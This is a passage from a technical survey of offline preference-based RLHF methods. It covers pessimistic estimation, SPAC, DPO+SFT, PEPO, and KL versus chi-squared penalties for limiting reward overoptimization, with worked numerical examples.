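records how much they differ in each direction. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true weights lie in an ellipsoid around the fitted weights $\hat\theta$:

$$(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top(\Sigma_{\mathcal D}+\lambda I)(\theta-\hat\theta)\le\alpha^2,\qquad \alpha=C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2n}+\lambda B^2}.$$

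Here $\lambda$ is a small number that keeps the matrix invertible, $B$ limits the length of the weight vector, and $\gamma$ shrinks exponentially as the allowed range of rewards grows. The ellipsoid is long in directions that the comparisons rarely test.

Pessimistic maximum likelihood scores each policy by the worst weights in the ellipsoid, for which there is a formula:

$$\hat\theta\cdot z_\pi-\alpha\sqrt{z_\pi^\top(\Sigma_{\mathcal D}+\lambda I)^{-1}z_\pi},\qquad z_\pi=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\big[\phi(x,\pi(x))\big]-v.$$

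The reference vector $v$ is needed because comparisons determine only differences in reward. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with two responses whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Both responses have the same first feature, so the data do not constrain its weight, and with $v=0$ the penalty on either response grows without limit as $\lambda$ shrinks. With $v=(1,0)$, the penalty on the first response is at most $\alpha$. As a rule of thumb, they suggest setting $v$ to the most common feature vector in the data.

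The formula also shows what pessimism does with responses that nobody compared. Take the four responses from the extrapolation example, with comparisons only between A and B, and set $v$ to the features of A. (Zhu and colleagues also require the weights to sum to zero. That would settle D's reward by assumption, so the calculation leaves it out.)

| Response | Features | Compared? | Penalty as $\lambda\to0$ |
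|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | yes | 0 |
| B | (½, ½) | yes | $\alpha$ |
| C | (0, 1) | no | $2\alpha$ |
| D | (1, 1) | no | unbounded |

If the fitted rewards put B 4.5 units and C 9 units above A, the pessimistic learner picks C whenever $\alpha$ is below 4.5, even though C never appears in the data. It rejects D at any sample size. The penalty accounts for sampling noise but not for the possibility that the linear rule fails at C.

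Zhu and colleagues prove that regret is at most on the order of the comparator's penalty. They also give a bandit with four responses in which the greedy policy's expected regret is at least 0.1 for every $n>1$, while the pessimistic policy's regret falls as $1/\sqrt n$. Over problems where the optimal policy's feature coverage (the square root in its penalty, without $\alpha$) is at most $\Lambda$, no method can achieve a better worst-case regret rate than $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$, and their method attains this rate up to constants.

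The offline algorithm of Xiong and colleagues extends pessimism to the KL-regularized objective. One version subtracts a penalty $b(x,y)$ from the fitted reward of each response separately. The pessimistic policy is then $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{(\hat r-b)/\beta}$ after normalization, and the earlier proof bounds its regret by $2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[b]$. However, penalizing each response separately can be more pessimistic than penalizing the whole policy. Suppose $v$ is the feature vector of B and a policy splits evenly between A and C. Under a linear reward, this policy is worth exactly as much as B, so a penalty on the whole policy is zero. A penalty on each response averages $\alpha$ because it cannot account for errors that cancel between A and C.

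Both methods need a fixed list of features. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not run directly on a neural network, and suggest heuristics instead, including the KL penalty that developers already use in RLHF.

### Confidence sets for any class of rewards

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, drop the linear assumption. Their confidence set contains every reward function that explains the labels nearly as well as the best one does. For a finite class $\mathcal R$ with log-likelihood $\ell$, one such set is

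$$\mathcal R_{\mathcal D}=\Big\{r\in\mathcal R:\;\ell(r)\ge\max_{r'\in\mathcal R}\ell(r')-\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)\Big\}.$$

The confidence set contains the true reward with probability at least $1-\delta$. For any fixed $r$, the ratio of its likelihood to that of the true reward averages 1 over the random labels, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds $|\mathcal R|/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta/|\mathcal R|$. Summing over the class bounds the total failure probability by $\delta$. Zhan and colleagues replace $|\mathcal R|$ with a covering number, which also works for infinite classes.

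To compare policies without knowing the shift in reward, write $V_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\mathbb{E}_\mu[r]$ for the advantage of a policy over the data. The learner chooses the policy with the largest worst-case advantage, $\min_{r\in\mathcal R_{\mathcal D}}V_r(\pi)$. Let $\tilde r$ be the reward in the set that is worst for the comparator. Then

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;V_{r^*}(\pi^*)-\min_{r\in\mathcal R_{\mathcal D}}V_r(\hat\pi)\;\le\;V_{r^*}(\pi^*)-V_{\tilde r}(\pi^*)\;\le\;\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}\varepsilon}.$$

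The last step uses the change-of-measure inequality. Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest mean squared error, on pairs from $\mu$, of any reward in the set. An argument like the one for maximum likelihood shows that $\varepsilon$ is also of order $\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)/n$. In the three-response example with $\mu=(0.90,\,0.09,\,0.01)$, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 guarantees regret of at most 0.18 against the even split between the first two responses. The corresponding bound for a greedy method is 1.18, because the learned policy could have coverage 100.

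The sampling distribution $\mu$ has zero advantage over itself under every reward function. If $\Pi$ contains $\mu$, the learned policy's worst-case advantage is therefore at least zero, and with probability $1-\delta$ its true value is no lower than $\mu$'s.

The obstacle is computation, because for every candidate policy the learner has to search through all the networks that fit the labels almost equally well and find the one least favourable to that policy. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard in general.

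The size of the reward class is also a problem. For a seven-billion-parameter reward network, $\log|\mathcal R|$ is again about $8\times10^{10}$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, two networks can differ by at most 1 in log-likelihood on each comparison, or 60,000 on a dataset of 60,000 comparisons. This is far smaller than $\log|\mathcal R|$, so the confidence set contains every network, and the cautious choice is to reproduce the sampling distribution. Applying the idea to a language model therefore requires a much narrower set than the proof justifies.

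### SPAC: an adversarial critic

Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play with Adversarial Critic* (SPAC), replace the hard limit on fit with a penalty. Their method alternates between a critic $f_t$, which plays the role of the reward model, and a policy $\pi_t$:

$$f_t=\arg\min_{f}\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[f]+\lambda\,\mathcal E_{\mathcal D}(f)\Big\},\qquad \pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{f_t(x,y)/\eta},$$

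where $\mathcal E_{\mathcal D}$ is the average negative log-likelihood of the labels. The critic looks for a reward that fits the labels but makes the current policy look poor. The policy then moves towards responses that the critic still rates highly, and the output is an equal mixture of the policies from all $T$ rounds.

Because the true reward is one of the functions the critic can choose and fits the labels nearly as well as any other, the critic's chosen $f_t$ can overstate the current policy's average advantage only slightly. $f_t$ may still overrate individual responses, and Ji and colleagues call this weaker property on-average pessimism. It means their algorithm doesn't have to compute a confidence bound for every response.

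The change of variables behind DPO removes the need for a separate reward network. Since $f_t$ equals $\eta\log(\pi_{t+1}/\pi_t)$ up to a constant for each prompt, SPAC can optimize the next policy directly. In each round, the current policy generates a response to every prompt. The training loss penalizes the implicit reward of these responses relative to that of the dataset responses and adds $\lambda$ times the DPO loss, with $\pi_t as the reference policy. A single round with a very large $\lambda$ is DPO, while $\lambda=0$ leaves only imitation of the dataset. SPAC needs new samples, as HyPO does, but no new preference labels.

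With $n$ comparisons, rewards between $-R$ and $R$, and responses from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the regret is of order

$$(\kappa\,\mathfrak C+R)\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}+R\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_1)}{T}}.$$

The data need to cover only the optimal policy. The coefficient $\mathfrak C$ measures how far the reward class's errors can grow when one response of a pair comes from that policy. The quantity $\kappa$ is exponential in $R$. The guarantee assumes that $\lambda$ is proportional to $\mathfrak C\sqrt n$, but $\mathfrak C$ is unknown. The DPO-style version also requires the true reward to stay inside a reward class that changes every round, because that class consists of whatever the policy class can express relative to $\pi_t$.

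Ji and colleagues tested a rather different method. They found a large $\lambda$ numerically unstable, so they wrapped the critic's term in a log-sigmoid and set $\lambda=1$. They ran three rounds, each on a third of the 60,000 comparisons in UltraFeedback. With three rounds and a KL divergence of 10, the last term of the bound is $1.8R$ before constants, which is close to $2R$, the upper limit on any policy's regret.

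SPAC raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's average score on six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning from 60.1 to 63.1 after one round and 64.5 after three. Two DPO models scored 62.0 and 62.3. These results come from a single random seed, and the tests do not measure human preference, so the results provide little evidence about overoptimization.

### From a max-min problem to DPO plus a likelihood term

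Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, start from a similar game and end up with a loss that needs no sampling. Their pessimistic policy solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\;\Big\{\eta\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)+\mathcal E_{\mathcal D}(r)\Big\},$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is a baseline policy that the data cover. The derivation has four steps.

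1. Swap the maximum and the minimum.
2. For a fixed reward, the inner maximum is now the standard KL-regularized problem. Its solution is $\pi_r\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$ and its value is the average of $\beta\log Z_r(x)$ over prompts.
3. By the log-ratio formula, $\beta\log Z_r(x)-r(x,y)=-\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$. Averaging this over $\pi_{\text{base}}$ accounts for everything inside the round brackets.
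4. Write the remaining term, $\mathcal E_{\mathcal D}(r)$, in terms of $\pi_r$. It becomes the DPO loss.

After dropping a constant, the learner minimizes

$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)-\eta\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

The second term is the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss, which raises the probability of given responses. Developers had already added it to DPO as a heuristic, and the derivation explains it as a penalty on rewards that the data do not support.

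The SFT term keeps probability from moving to the third response in Song and colleagues' counterexample, where the policies $(0.75c,\;0.25c,\;1-c)$ all have the same DPO loss. With $\pi_{\text{base}}=\pi_{\text{ref}}=(0.5,\,0.5,\,0)$, the term equals $-\eta\beta\log c$ plus a constant, so the loss within this family is smallest at $c=1$. The term also pulls the odds between the first two responses slightly towards even.

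Liu and colleagues give an even smaller example, with three responses whose rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0 and a single comparison in which the first beats the second. DPO's loss is lowest when the second response has probability zero, regardless of how the rest is divided between the first and third. Adding a term that favors a higher log-probability for the winner moves all the probability to the first. That is the best response in this example, but the term would have done the same for a response that won only because of annotator noise.

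#### Where convexity comes in

Swapping the maximum and the minimum is not always valid. Suppose two reward functions fit the labels equally well, the KL penalty is negligible, and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ always gives the third response.

| Response | Under one reward | Under the other |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 1 |
| Third | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If the learner must always give one response, the pessimistic choice is the third, which is worth 0.4 under either reward. After the swap, the learner picks one of the two rewards and takes the best policy for it, which could be worth 0 under the other. If the policy class contains mixtures and the reward class contains averages, both orders return the same policy, an even split between the first two responses, which is worth 0.5.

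The minimax theorem needs a convex set of policies and a convex set of rewards. Liu and colleagues let $\pi$ range over every policy with the same support as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is a convex set. The policies that a network can represent do not form a convex set, because averaging the output probabilities of two networks generally gives a policy that no network of that architecture can express. The final loss is minimized over policies, so a convex reward class corresponds to a policy class that contains the normalized geometric average of any two members. Network classes generally lack this property too. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) therefore lists the guarantee as holding only for convex classes.

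Where the assumptions hold, the regret against any policy is of order $C^2\sqrt{\mathcal N/n}$, where $\mathcal N$ is the complexity of the reward class and $C$ measures how well the data cover that policy and the baseline. The bound contains $C^2$ rather than $C$ because $\eta$ is set without knowledge of $C$. A reward with mean squared error $\varepsilon$ on the data can understate the regret by about $C\sqrt\varepsilon$, but the adversary incurs a fit penalty of about $\varepsilon/\eta$ for choosing it. Its net gain is therefore at most about $\eta C^2/4$, the maximum of $C\sqrt\varepsilon-\varepsilon/\eta$ over $\varepsilon$. With $\eta$ proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, this is of order $C^2/\sqrt n$. If $C$ were known, setting $\eta$ to $1/(C\sqrt n)$ would give $C/\sqrt n$.

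Barla and colleagues object that the method assumes $\mu$ is known. This seems too strict, because the SFT term needs only samples from $\pi_{\text{base}}$, not probabilities, and the preferred responses in the dataset come from a distribution that gives each response at most twice its probability under $\mu$. Huang and colleagues give a stronger reason for doubt by constructing a case in which DPO+SFT still overoptimizes.

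Two related proposals appeared the same year. Cen and others derived a guarantee for a pessimistic form of DPO, but according to Barla and colleagues, it still contains an all-policy coverage term. Fisch and others first trained an ensemble of reward models and then fitted the policy to it, which reduced overoptimization in their experiments.

### PEPO: agreement among models trained on separate data

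Barla and colleagues measure uncertainty by the disagreement between models, whereas the methods described so far use a formula, a confidence set or a baseline policy. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Ensemble based Preference Optimization (PEPO), splits the comparisons into $L$ disjoint subsets and trains one DPO-style policy $\tilde\pi^\ell$ on each. It then assigns each response the lowest probability that any of these policies gives it, and normalizes.

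With two members and three responses, the calculation looks like this:

| Response | First member | Second member | Lower of the two | PEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 77% |
| Second | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 15% |
| Third | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 8% |

Only one of the two members gives the third response a high implicit reward, so the ensemble assigns it little probability. Before taking the minimum, the full algorithm also corrects for the arbitrary shift in each member's implicit reward by subtracting that member's average log-ratio on responses to the same prompt in the other subsets.

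The minimum acts as a lower confidence bound because the subsets are independent. If each member underestimates a response with probability at least one quarter, all $L$ overestimate it with probability at most $(3/4)^L$, which shrinks quickly as $L$ grows. A shift in each member's loss helps ensure that members underestimate this often. For a response that won $k$ of $N$ comparisons with another, the shift is the gap in log-odds between $k/N$ and $k/(N+2)$. The shift is 0.005 after 600 wins in 1,000 comparisons and 1.10 after one win in two.

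The guarantee is for the tabular setting, in which each response to each prompt has its own parameter. With $|\mathcal X|$ prompts, $|\mathcal A|$ responses and rewards between 0 and $R$, the regularized regret against any comparator is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}e^{R}\,|\mathcal X|\,|\mathcal A|^2\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

up to logarithmic factors, and a faster rate applies when $\beta$ is large. Only the comparator's $L_1$ coverage by $\mu$ appears, and the algorithm needs neither that coefficient nor any knowledge of $\mu$. This matters for datasets such as UltraFeedback, whose responses partly come from proprietary models that do not reveal their probabilities.

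In a simulation with three responses, the best response appeared in the data 93% of the time, but $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ produced it only 0.025% of the time. PEPO found this response, but χPO, a variant of DPO that measures uncertainty by distance from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, failed because it treated the response with the most support in the data as the most uncertain.

The tabular theorem is hard to apply to a language model. It requires $L=3.5\log(|\mathcal X||\mathcal A|^2/\delta)$ members, where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of possible responses, about $10^{470}$ for responses of 100 tokens. That gives about 7,600 members for a single prompt, while the experiments use two or three. A new prompt also has no responses in any subset, so the correction for the shift has nothing to average. Barla and colleagues name the extension to general policy classes with unknown $\mu$ as their main open question.

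To sample from the combined policy without computing the normalizing sum, one can draw a response from any member and accept it with probability equal to the lowest probability any member gives it, divided by the probability the chosen member gives it. The example needs about 1.5 draws per accepted response on average. If two members each gave 98% to a different response and 1% to each of the others, the average would be about 33. To save time, Barla and colleagues ran their large experiments with a version that combines the members token by token, which the theorem does not cover.

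They trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models and a 34-billion-parameter one on UltraFeedback, with each ensemble member a small set of extra weights on a shared network. An AI judge compared the answers with those of the starting model on AlpacaEval 2. DPO's win rate rose for the first few passes through the data and then fell clearly on every model. Stopping at the lowest validation loss did not help, because it selected a checkpoint with a worse win rate than the best one. With enough members, PEPO's win rate rose and stayed up. For two of the models they also report rival pessimistic methods, each at its best epoch:

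| Starting model | PEPO | χPO | DPO+SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The gaps are large enough to take seriously, but the standard errors of 1.2 to 1.6 points reflect only variation between test questions, not between training runs. The table also cannot show how much of the gain comes from pessimism, since combining several models often improves answers anyway. Larger ensembles did worse on the 7-billion-parameter models because each member was trained on less data, which is consistent with the theoretical case for using the smallest ensemble that is still pessimistic.

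### Does pessimism rule out improvement?

A learner that discounts unfamiliar responses can still do much better than the policy that produced its data, because the single-policy guarantee holds against every covered policy at once, and some of these can be much better than the data-producing policy. Suppose $\mu$ gives a response with reward 1 on 10% of draws and responses with reward 0 otherwise, so its value is 0.1. The policy that always gives the good response has coverage 10, so with $\varepsilon=0.001$ the confidence-set bound limits regret to 0.1 and guarantees a value of at least 0.9. The good response can differ between prompts, and no model that contributed to the data needs to have done well across prompts.

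The objection still holds for responses that are rare and share no features with common ones. At coverage 10,000 and the same $\varepsilon$, the bound is 3.2, which guarantees nothing when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The two-world argument shows that no other offline learner can guarantee more for these responses. But pessimism is still a choice about which risk to take. Suppose one response is certainly worth 0.5 and another is worth between 0.4 and 1. A learner that maximises the lower confidence bound picks the first and could miss a gain of 0.5, although picking the second would lose at most 0.1. For a model that already works acceptably, avoiding a decline is usually a better aim than seeking a possible gain.

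When an uncertain response might be good, the remedy is to collect more preference data on it. *OPRIDE* (2026), a method for preference-based reinforcement learning, uses a pessimistic value estimate to select a set of candidate policies. It then picks the two candidates whose values are most uncertain, has an annotator compare a trajectory from each, and adds the resulting preference to the dataset.

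## KL and chi-squared penalties compared

DPO and two-stage RLHF use a KL penalty to discourage the policy from moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as the penalty in most RLHF implementations as of 2026. Huang and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is too weak to provide the pessimism a learner needs, and that a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence does provide it. Their argument assumes that the compared responses come from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

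### What each penalty measures

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over the policy's responses. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself, up to a constant shift and scale. When the data come from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the average ratio is the $L_1$ coverage coefficient $C^\pi=1+2D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so a chi-squared penalty is a penalty on $L_1$ coverage.

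The KL divergence is never more than $\log C^\pi$, so it can stay small while coverage becomes very poor. Suppose a policy gives 1% of its output to a response that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ produces once in a million draws, and scales the other probabilities down to make room. The KL divergence is

$$0.01\log\frac{0.01}{10^{-6}}+0.99\log 0.99\approx0.092-0.010=0.082,$$

while the $L_1$ coverage is $0.01\times10{,}000+0.99^2\approx101$. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, explain the gap by writing both divergences as averages of a function of the log-ratio. For large ratios, that function grows linearly for KL and exponentially for chi-squared. The rare response has a log-ratio of 9.2, which contributes 9.2 to the first average and 10,000 to the second, before weighting by the 1%.

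If rewards lie between 0 and 1, moving 1% of the probability can lower the expected reward by at most 0.01, so this policy does little harm. But the KL penalty is also small for larger moves. At $\beta=0.05$, moving half of the probability to the same response incurs a KL penalty of 0.31 units of reward. If the fitted reward is 1 for that response and 0 for all others, the move appears to gain 0.5, which is more than the penalty. With the same $\beta$, the chi-squared penalty for this move is about 6,250.

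More data helps less under a KL limit than under a coverage limit. Suppose the fit overrates one response by 1 and is right elsewhere. Its mean squared error over responses from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ then equals that response's probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so if the response is a million times rarer than in the example, the error is a million times smaller. A policy with a KL divergence of 0.082 can still produce the response 0.39% of the time, down from 1%, while a policy with coverage 101 can produce it only 0.001% of the time. In general, for errors between 0 and 1 with mean squared error $\varepsilon$ on the data, the KL divergence limits the average error under the policy to about $(\mathrm{KL}+1)/\log(1/\varepsilon)$, while coverage limits it to $\sqrt{C^\pi\varepsilon}$.

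Laidlaw and colleagues reach the chi-squared penalty from a different starting point, without preference data. They assume only that a proxy reward has correlation $c$ with the true reward on responses from a base policy. They prove that a new policy's gain in true reward, in standard deviations, is at least

$$\frac1c\Big(\text{gain in proxy reward}-\sqrt{(1-c^2)(C^\pi-1)}\Big),$$

with the proxy gain also in standard deviations. For the policy with coverage 101 and a correlation of 0.9, the proxy must rise by 4.4 standard deviations before the theorem guarantees any true improvement. The correlation is unknown in practice, although a developer with accurate labels for a sample of base responses could estimate it.

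### How far the optimal policies can move

The optimal policy under a KL penalty has the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}=e^{(r-Z)/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward and $Z$ is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities sum to one. Under a pure chi-squared penalty, the best policy may give some responses probability zero, and one can then no longer read their rewards off the policy. Huang and colleagues avoid this by penalizing $\beta(D_{\chi^2}+\mathrm{KL})$, the mixed chi-squared penalty. Its optimal policy satisfies

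$$r=\beta\,\phi\Big(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big)+Z,\qquad \phi(z)=z+\log z,$$

with a different constant $Z$. The function $\phi$ is called the link, and its inverse $\phi^{-1}$ turns a shifted, scaled reward into a probability ratio. For KL alone, the link is the logarithm and its inverse is the exponential.

| $(r-Z)/\beta$ | Ratio under KL | Ratio under the mixed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
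| 1 | 2.7 | 1 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 7.9 |
| 20 | 490 million | 17.2 |

For small ratios, the logarithm dominates $\phi$ and both inverses behave like exponentials. For large ratios, the linear term dominates, so the mixed inverse is nearly linear. Huang and colleagues show that $\phi^{-1}(z)$ lies between $z/2$ and $z$ whenever $z\ge1$.

If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, this difference limits the largest ratio. The ratios average 1 under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so the smallest is at most 1 and its link value is at most $\phi(1)=1$. Link values differ by at most $R/\beta$, so the largest is at most $1+R/\beta$. The largest ratio is at least 1, so its logarithm is not negative and the ratio is also at most $1+R/\beta$. Under KL alone, the limit is the larger $e^{R/\beta}$ given earlier.

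With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the limits are 11 for the mixed penalty and about 22,000 for KL. Halving $\beta$ raises the first to 21 and squares the second, to about 490 million. Under both penalties, the policy can reduce a bad response's probability by a factor of order $e^{R/\beta}$, so the mixed penalty restricts increases much more than decreases.

The restriction also applies to good responses that are rare. At $\beta=0.1$, if a response has a probability of one in a million under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the mixed penalty keeps its probability from exceeding 11 in a million, however high its reward. Under the KL penalty, its probability rises to about 2% if its reward is 1 and every other response has a reward of 0.

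### An example with four responses

Huang and colleagues illustrate the consequences with one prompt and four responses. Two are rare, each with probability $1/(2n)$ under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. The learner considers only two reward functions. Both assign 0.5 and 0 to the other two responses, a baseline and a common bad response, respectively. One function assigns 1 to the first rare response and 0 to the second, and the other swaps these values.

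With $n=100$, the dataset contains 200 responses, and the probability that neither rare response appears among them is $0.99^{200}\approx13\%$. In that case, the two reward functions fit the labels equally well, and the learner may select the wrong one. The table shows the resulting policies at $\beta=0.1$.

| Response | $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | True reward | Fitted reward | DPO | Mixed chi-squared |
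|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40.1% | 93.4% |
| Common, bad | 49% | 0 | 0 | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| Rare, good | 0.5% | 1 | 0 | 0.003% | 0.04% |
| Rare, bad | 0.5% | 0 | 1 | 59.6% | 2.9% |

For DPO, the weight of each response is its reference probability times $e^{\hat r/\beta}$. The baseline has weight $0.5\,e^5\approx74.2$ and the rare bad response has weight $0.005\,e^{10}\approx110.1$. The other two responses add 0.5 in total, so the rare bad response gets $110.1/184.8\approx59.6\%$ of the probability. For the mixed penalty, solving for $Z$ numerically gives policy-to-reference probability ratios of 1.87 for the baseline and 5.74 for the rare bad response.

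No learner can expect to match the rare good response with these data, but the baseline has a coverage of only 2. Compared with a policy that always gives the baseline, which has a value of 0.5, DPO's regret is 0.30 and the chi-squared policy's is 0.03. DPO's policy has a value of 0.20, less than the reference policy's 0.26. DPO also lowers the probability of both responses in the data, including the baseline, which annotators prefer to the common bad response 62% of the time. Song and colleagues showed that this shift can be desirable when shared features indicate a better response, but here it results from a wrong guess about a response that nobody compared.

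A different $\beta$ changes the result:

| $\beta$ | DPO: rare bad response | DPO: regret | Mixed: rare bad response | Mixed: regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.5% | 0.498 | 5.1% | 0.026 |
| 0.07 | 92.7% | 0.463 | 3.8% | 0.022 |
| 0.1 | 59.6% | 0.299 | 2.9% | 0.033 |
| 0.22 | 8.1% | 0.082 | 1.5% | 0.118 |
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.187 | 0.7% | 0.215 |

Under DPO, the rare bad response overtakes the baseline when $e^{1/(2\beta)}$ exceeds $n$, that is, when $\beta<1/(2\log n)\approx0.109$. A larger $\beta$ reduces this overoptimization but keeps the policy close to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which produces the common bad response almost half the time. At $\beta=1$, DPO still produces that response 37% of the time. This loss is bias, which would occur even with a perfect reward. Because the mixed penalty is stronger than DPO's KL penalty at equal $\beta$, a fair comparison uses each method's best setting.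 DPO's best $\beta$ is about 0.22, with a regret of 0.08, whereas the mixed penalty does best near 0.07, with a regret of 0.02.

The example makes DPO look worse than it is. With $\beta$ near $1/\log n$, DPO's regret is about $1/\sqrt n$, so it shrinks with more data. The result also depends on the learner choosing the wrong reward. If the learner broke the tie with a coin flip, it would choose the right reward half the time, and DPO's policy at $\beta=0.1$ would then be worth 0.80. Averaged over both outcomes, DPO's policy is worth 0.499 and the chi-squared policy 0.482. The chi-squared penalty therefore protects against the bad outcome but slightly lowers the average value.

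### No setting of β rescues DPO

Huang and colleagues add a second prompt in their appendix to show that no choice of $\beta$ works well. The two prompts are equally likely. The new one has a baseline response with probability 50% and reward $\zeta=\log2/(2\log n)$, which is about 0.075 at $n=100$, and its other responses have reward 0. Avoiding overoptimization on the original prompt requires a large $\beta$, which prevents the policy from learning such a small difference in reward on the new one. Whenever $\beta\ge1/(2\log n)$, the odds of the new baseline against all other responses are at most $e^{\zeta/\beta}\le2$, so the policy chooses it at most two thirds of the time.

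Their Proposition A.1 then states that, for every $n\ge2$, there is a problem of this kind in which DPO has the following regret with probability at least 0.06:

- at least $1/16$ if $\beta\le1/(2\log n)$;
- at least $\log2/(16\log n)$ if $\beta\ge1/(2\log n)$.

The comparator always gives the baseline, which $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ produces half the time for either prompt. On the same problem, the mixed chi-squared penalty with a suitable $\beta$ has regret of order $1/\sqrt n$. Raising $n$ from 100 to 100 million divides $1/\sqrt n$ by 1,000 but $1/\log n$ only by 4. The constants in the lower bounds are small, though. The second lower bound is 0.009 at $n=100$. Ignoring the constant in the chi-squared bound, the second lower bound exceeds $1/\sqrt n$ only above about 65,000 comparisons.

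The proposition also covers DPO+SFT, whatever the weight on the SFT term. The single-policy guarantee for DPO+SFT does not apply because it requires a convex reward class, and the class in this problem has only two members. When the rare responses are missing from the data, the two candidate policies have the same DPO loss. They also have the same SFT loss, because their rewards differ only by exchanging two responses that are equally likely under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so adding the SFT term does not distinguish the two policies.

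Adding the mixtures of the two rewards to the class would fix DPO+SFT. For the original prompt at $n=100$ and $\beta=0.1$, DPO+SFT with any positive weight on the SFT term would then select the even mixture, which scores both rare responses at 0.5. The policy would give the baseline 97% of the time, with a regret of only 0.003. Plain DPO would still have the same loss for every mixture.

#### How adversarial is the construction?

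The problem satisfies the usual assumptions: annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the reward class contains the true reward. The adversarial choices are in other parts of the problem.

The proof assumes that the learner breaks every tie in favour of the wrong reward. If the learner breaks ties at random, the same regret occurs with half the probability, so the failure does not depend on adversarial tie-breaking. It also does not require an exact tie. At $n=100$, another 27% of datasets contain exactly one rare response, and the single comparison with that response favours the wrong reward about 38% of the time.

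The restriction to two candidate rewards matters more, because it forces the learner to believe that one of the rare responses is excellent without evidence for either. A neural network could extrapolate in a similar way, but the proposition doesn't show that real networks do. The problem also changes with $n$: as $n$ grows, the rare responses become rarer and $\zeta$ shrinks. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that, for the larger values of $\beta$, their construction doesn't show that DPO fails to converge on one fixed problem. It does rule out a guarantee over general classes for DPO or DPO+SFT that matches the chi-squared rate and depends only on the comparator's coverage.

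### Regret under each objective

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, compare the penalties without relying on one example. They mainly study data with numerical rewards, and extend the results to comparisons. If a learner fits a reward $\hat r$ and optimizes it exactly, its regret in the KL-regularized objective is at most

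$$\frac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}\big[(\hat r-r^*)^2\big],$$

where $\tilde\pi$ is the KL-optimal policy for some reward between $\hat r$ and $r^*$. With a chi-squared penalty, the regret in the chi-squared objective is at most

$$\frac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(\hat r-r^*)^2\big].$$

The second bound contains the error on the data but no coverage coefficient. In the four-response example, the wrong fit is off by 1 on two responses with a total probability of 1%, so the chi-squared bound is $0.01/0.1=0.1$. The KL bound can be much larger, because $\tilde\pi$ may put most of its probability on one of those responses.

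The bound avoids a coverage term only for the regularized objective, whose best policy is itself close to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If the only good response has probability one in a million under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the best chi-squared policy at $\beta=0.1$ almost never gives it, so a learner can have no regularized regret and still get almost none of the available reward. Bounding plain regret requires adding back the comparator's penalty, which is $\beta(C^{\pi^*}-1)/2$ for pure chi-squared, so the bound then depends on coverage, but only of the comparator.

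Zhao and colleagues also prove that, under the KL objective, the worst-case sample size needed for a given accuracy must grow in proportion to the optimal policy's coverage, whichever algorithm the learner uses. But a KL-regularized learner needs coverage of only the optimal policy if it first makes the fitted reward pessimistic by subtracting an uncertainty bonus, because the average over $\tilde\pi$ then becomes an average over the optimal policy.

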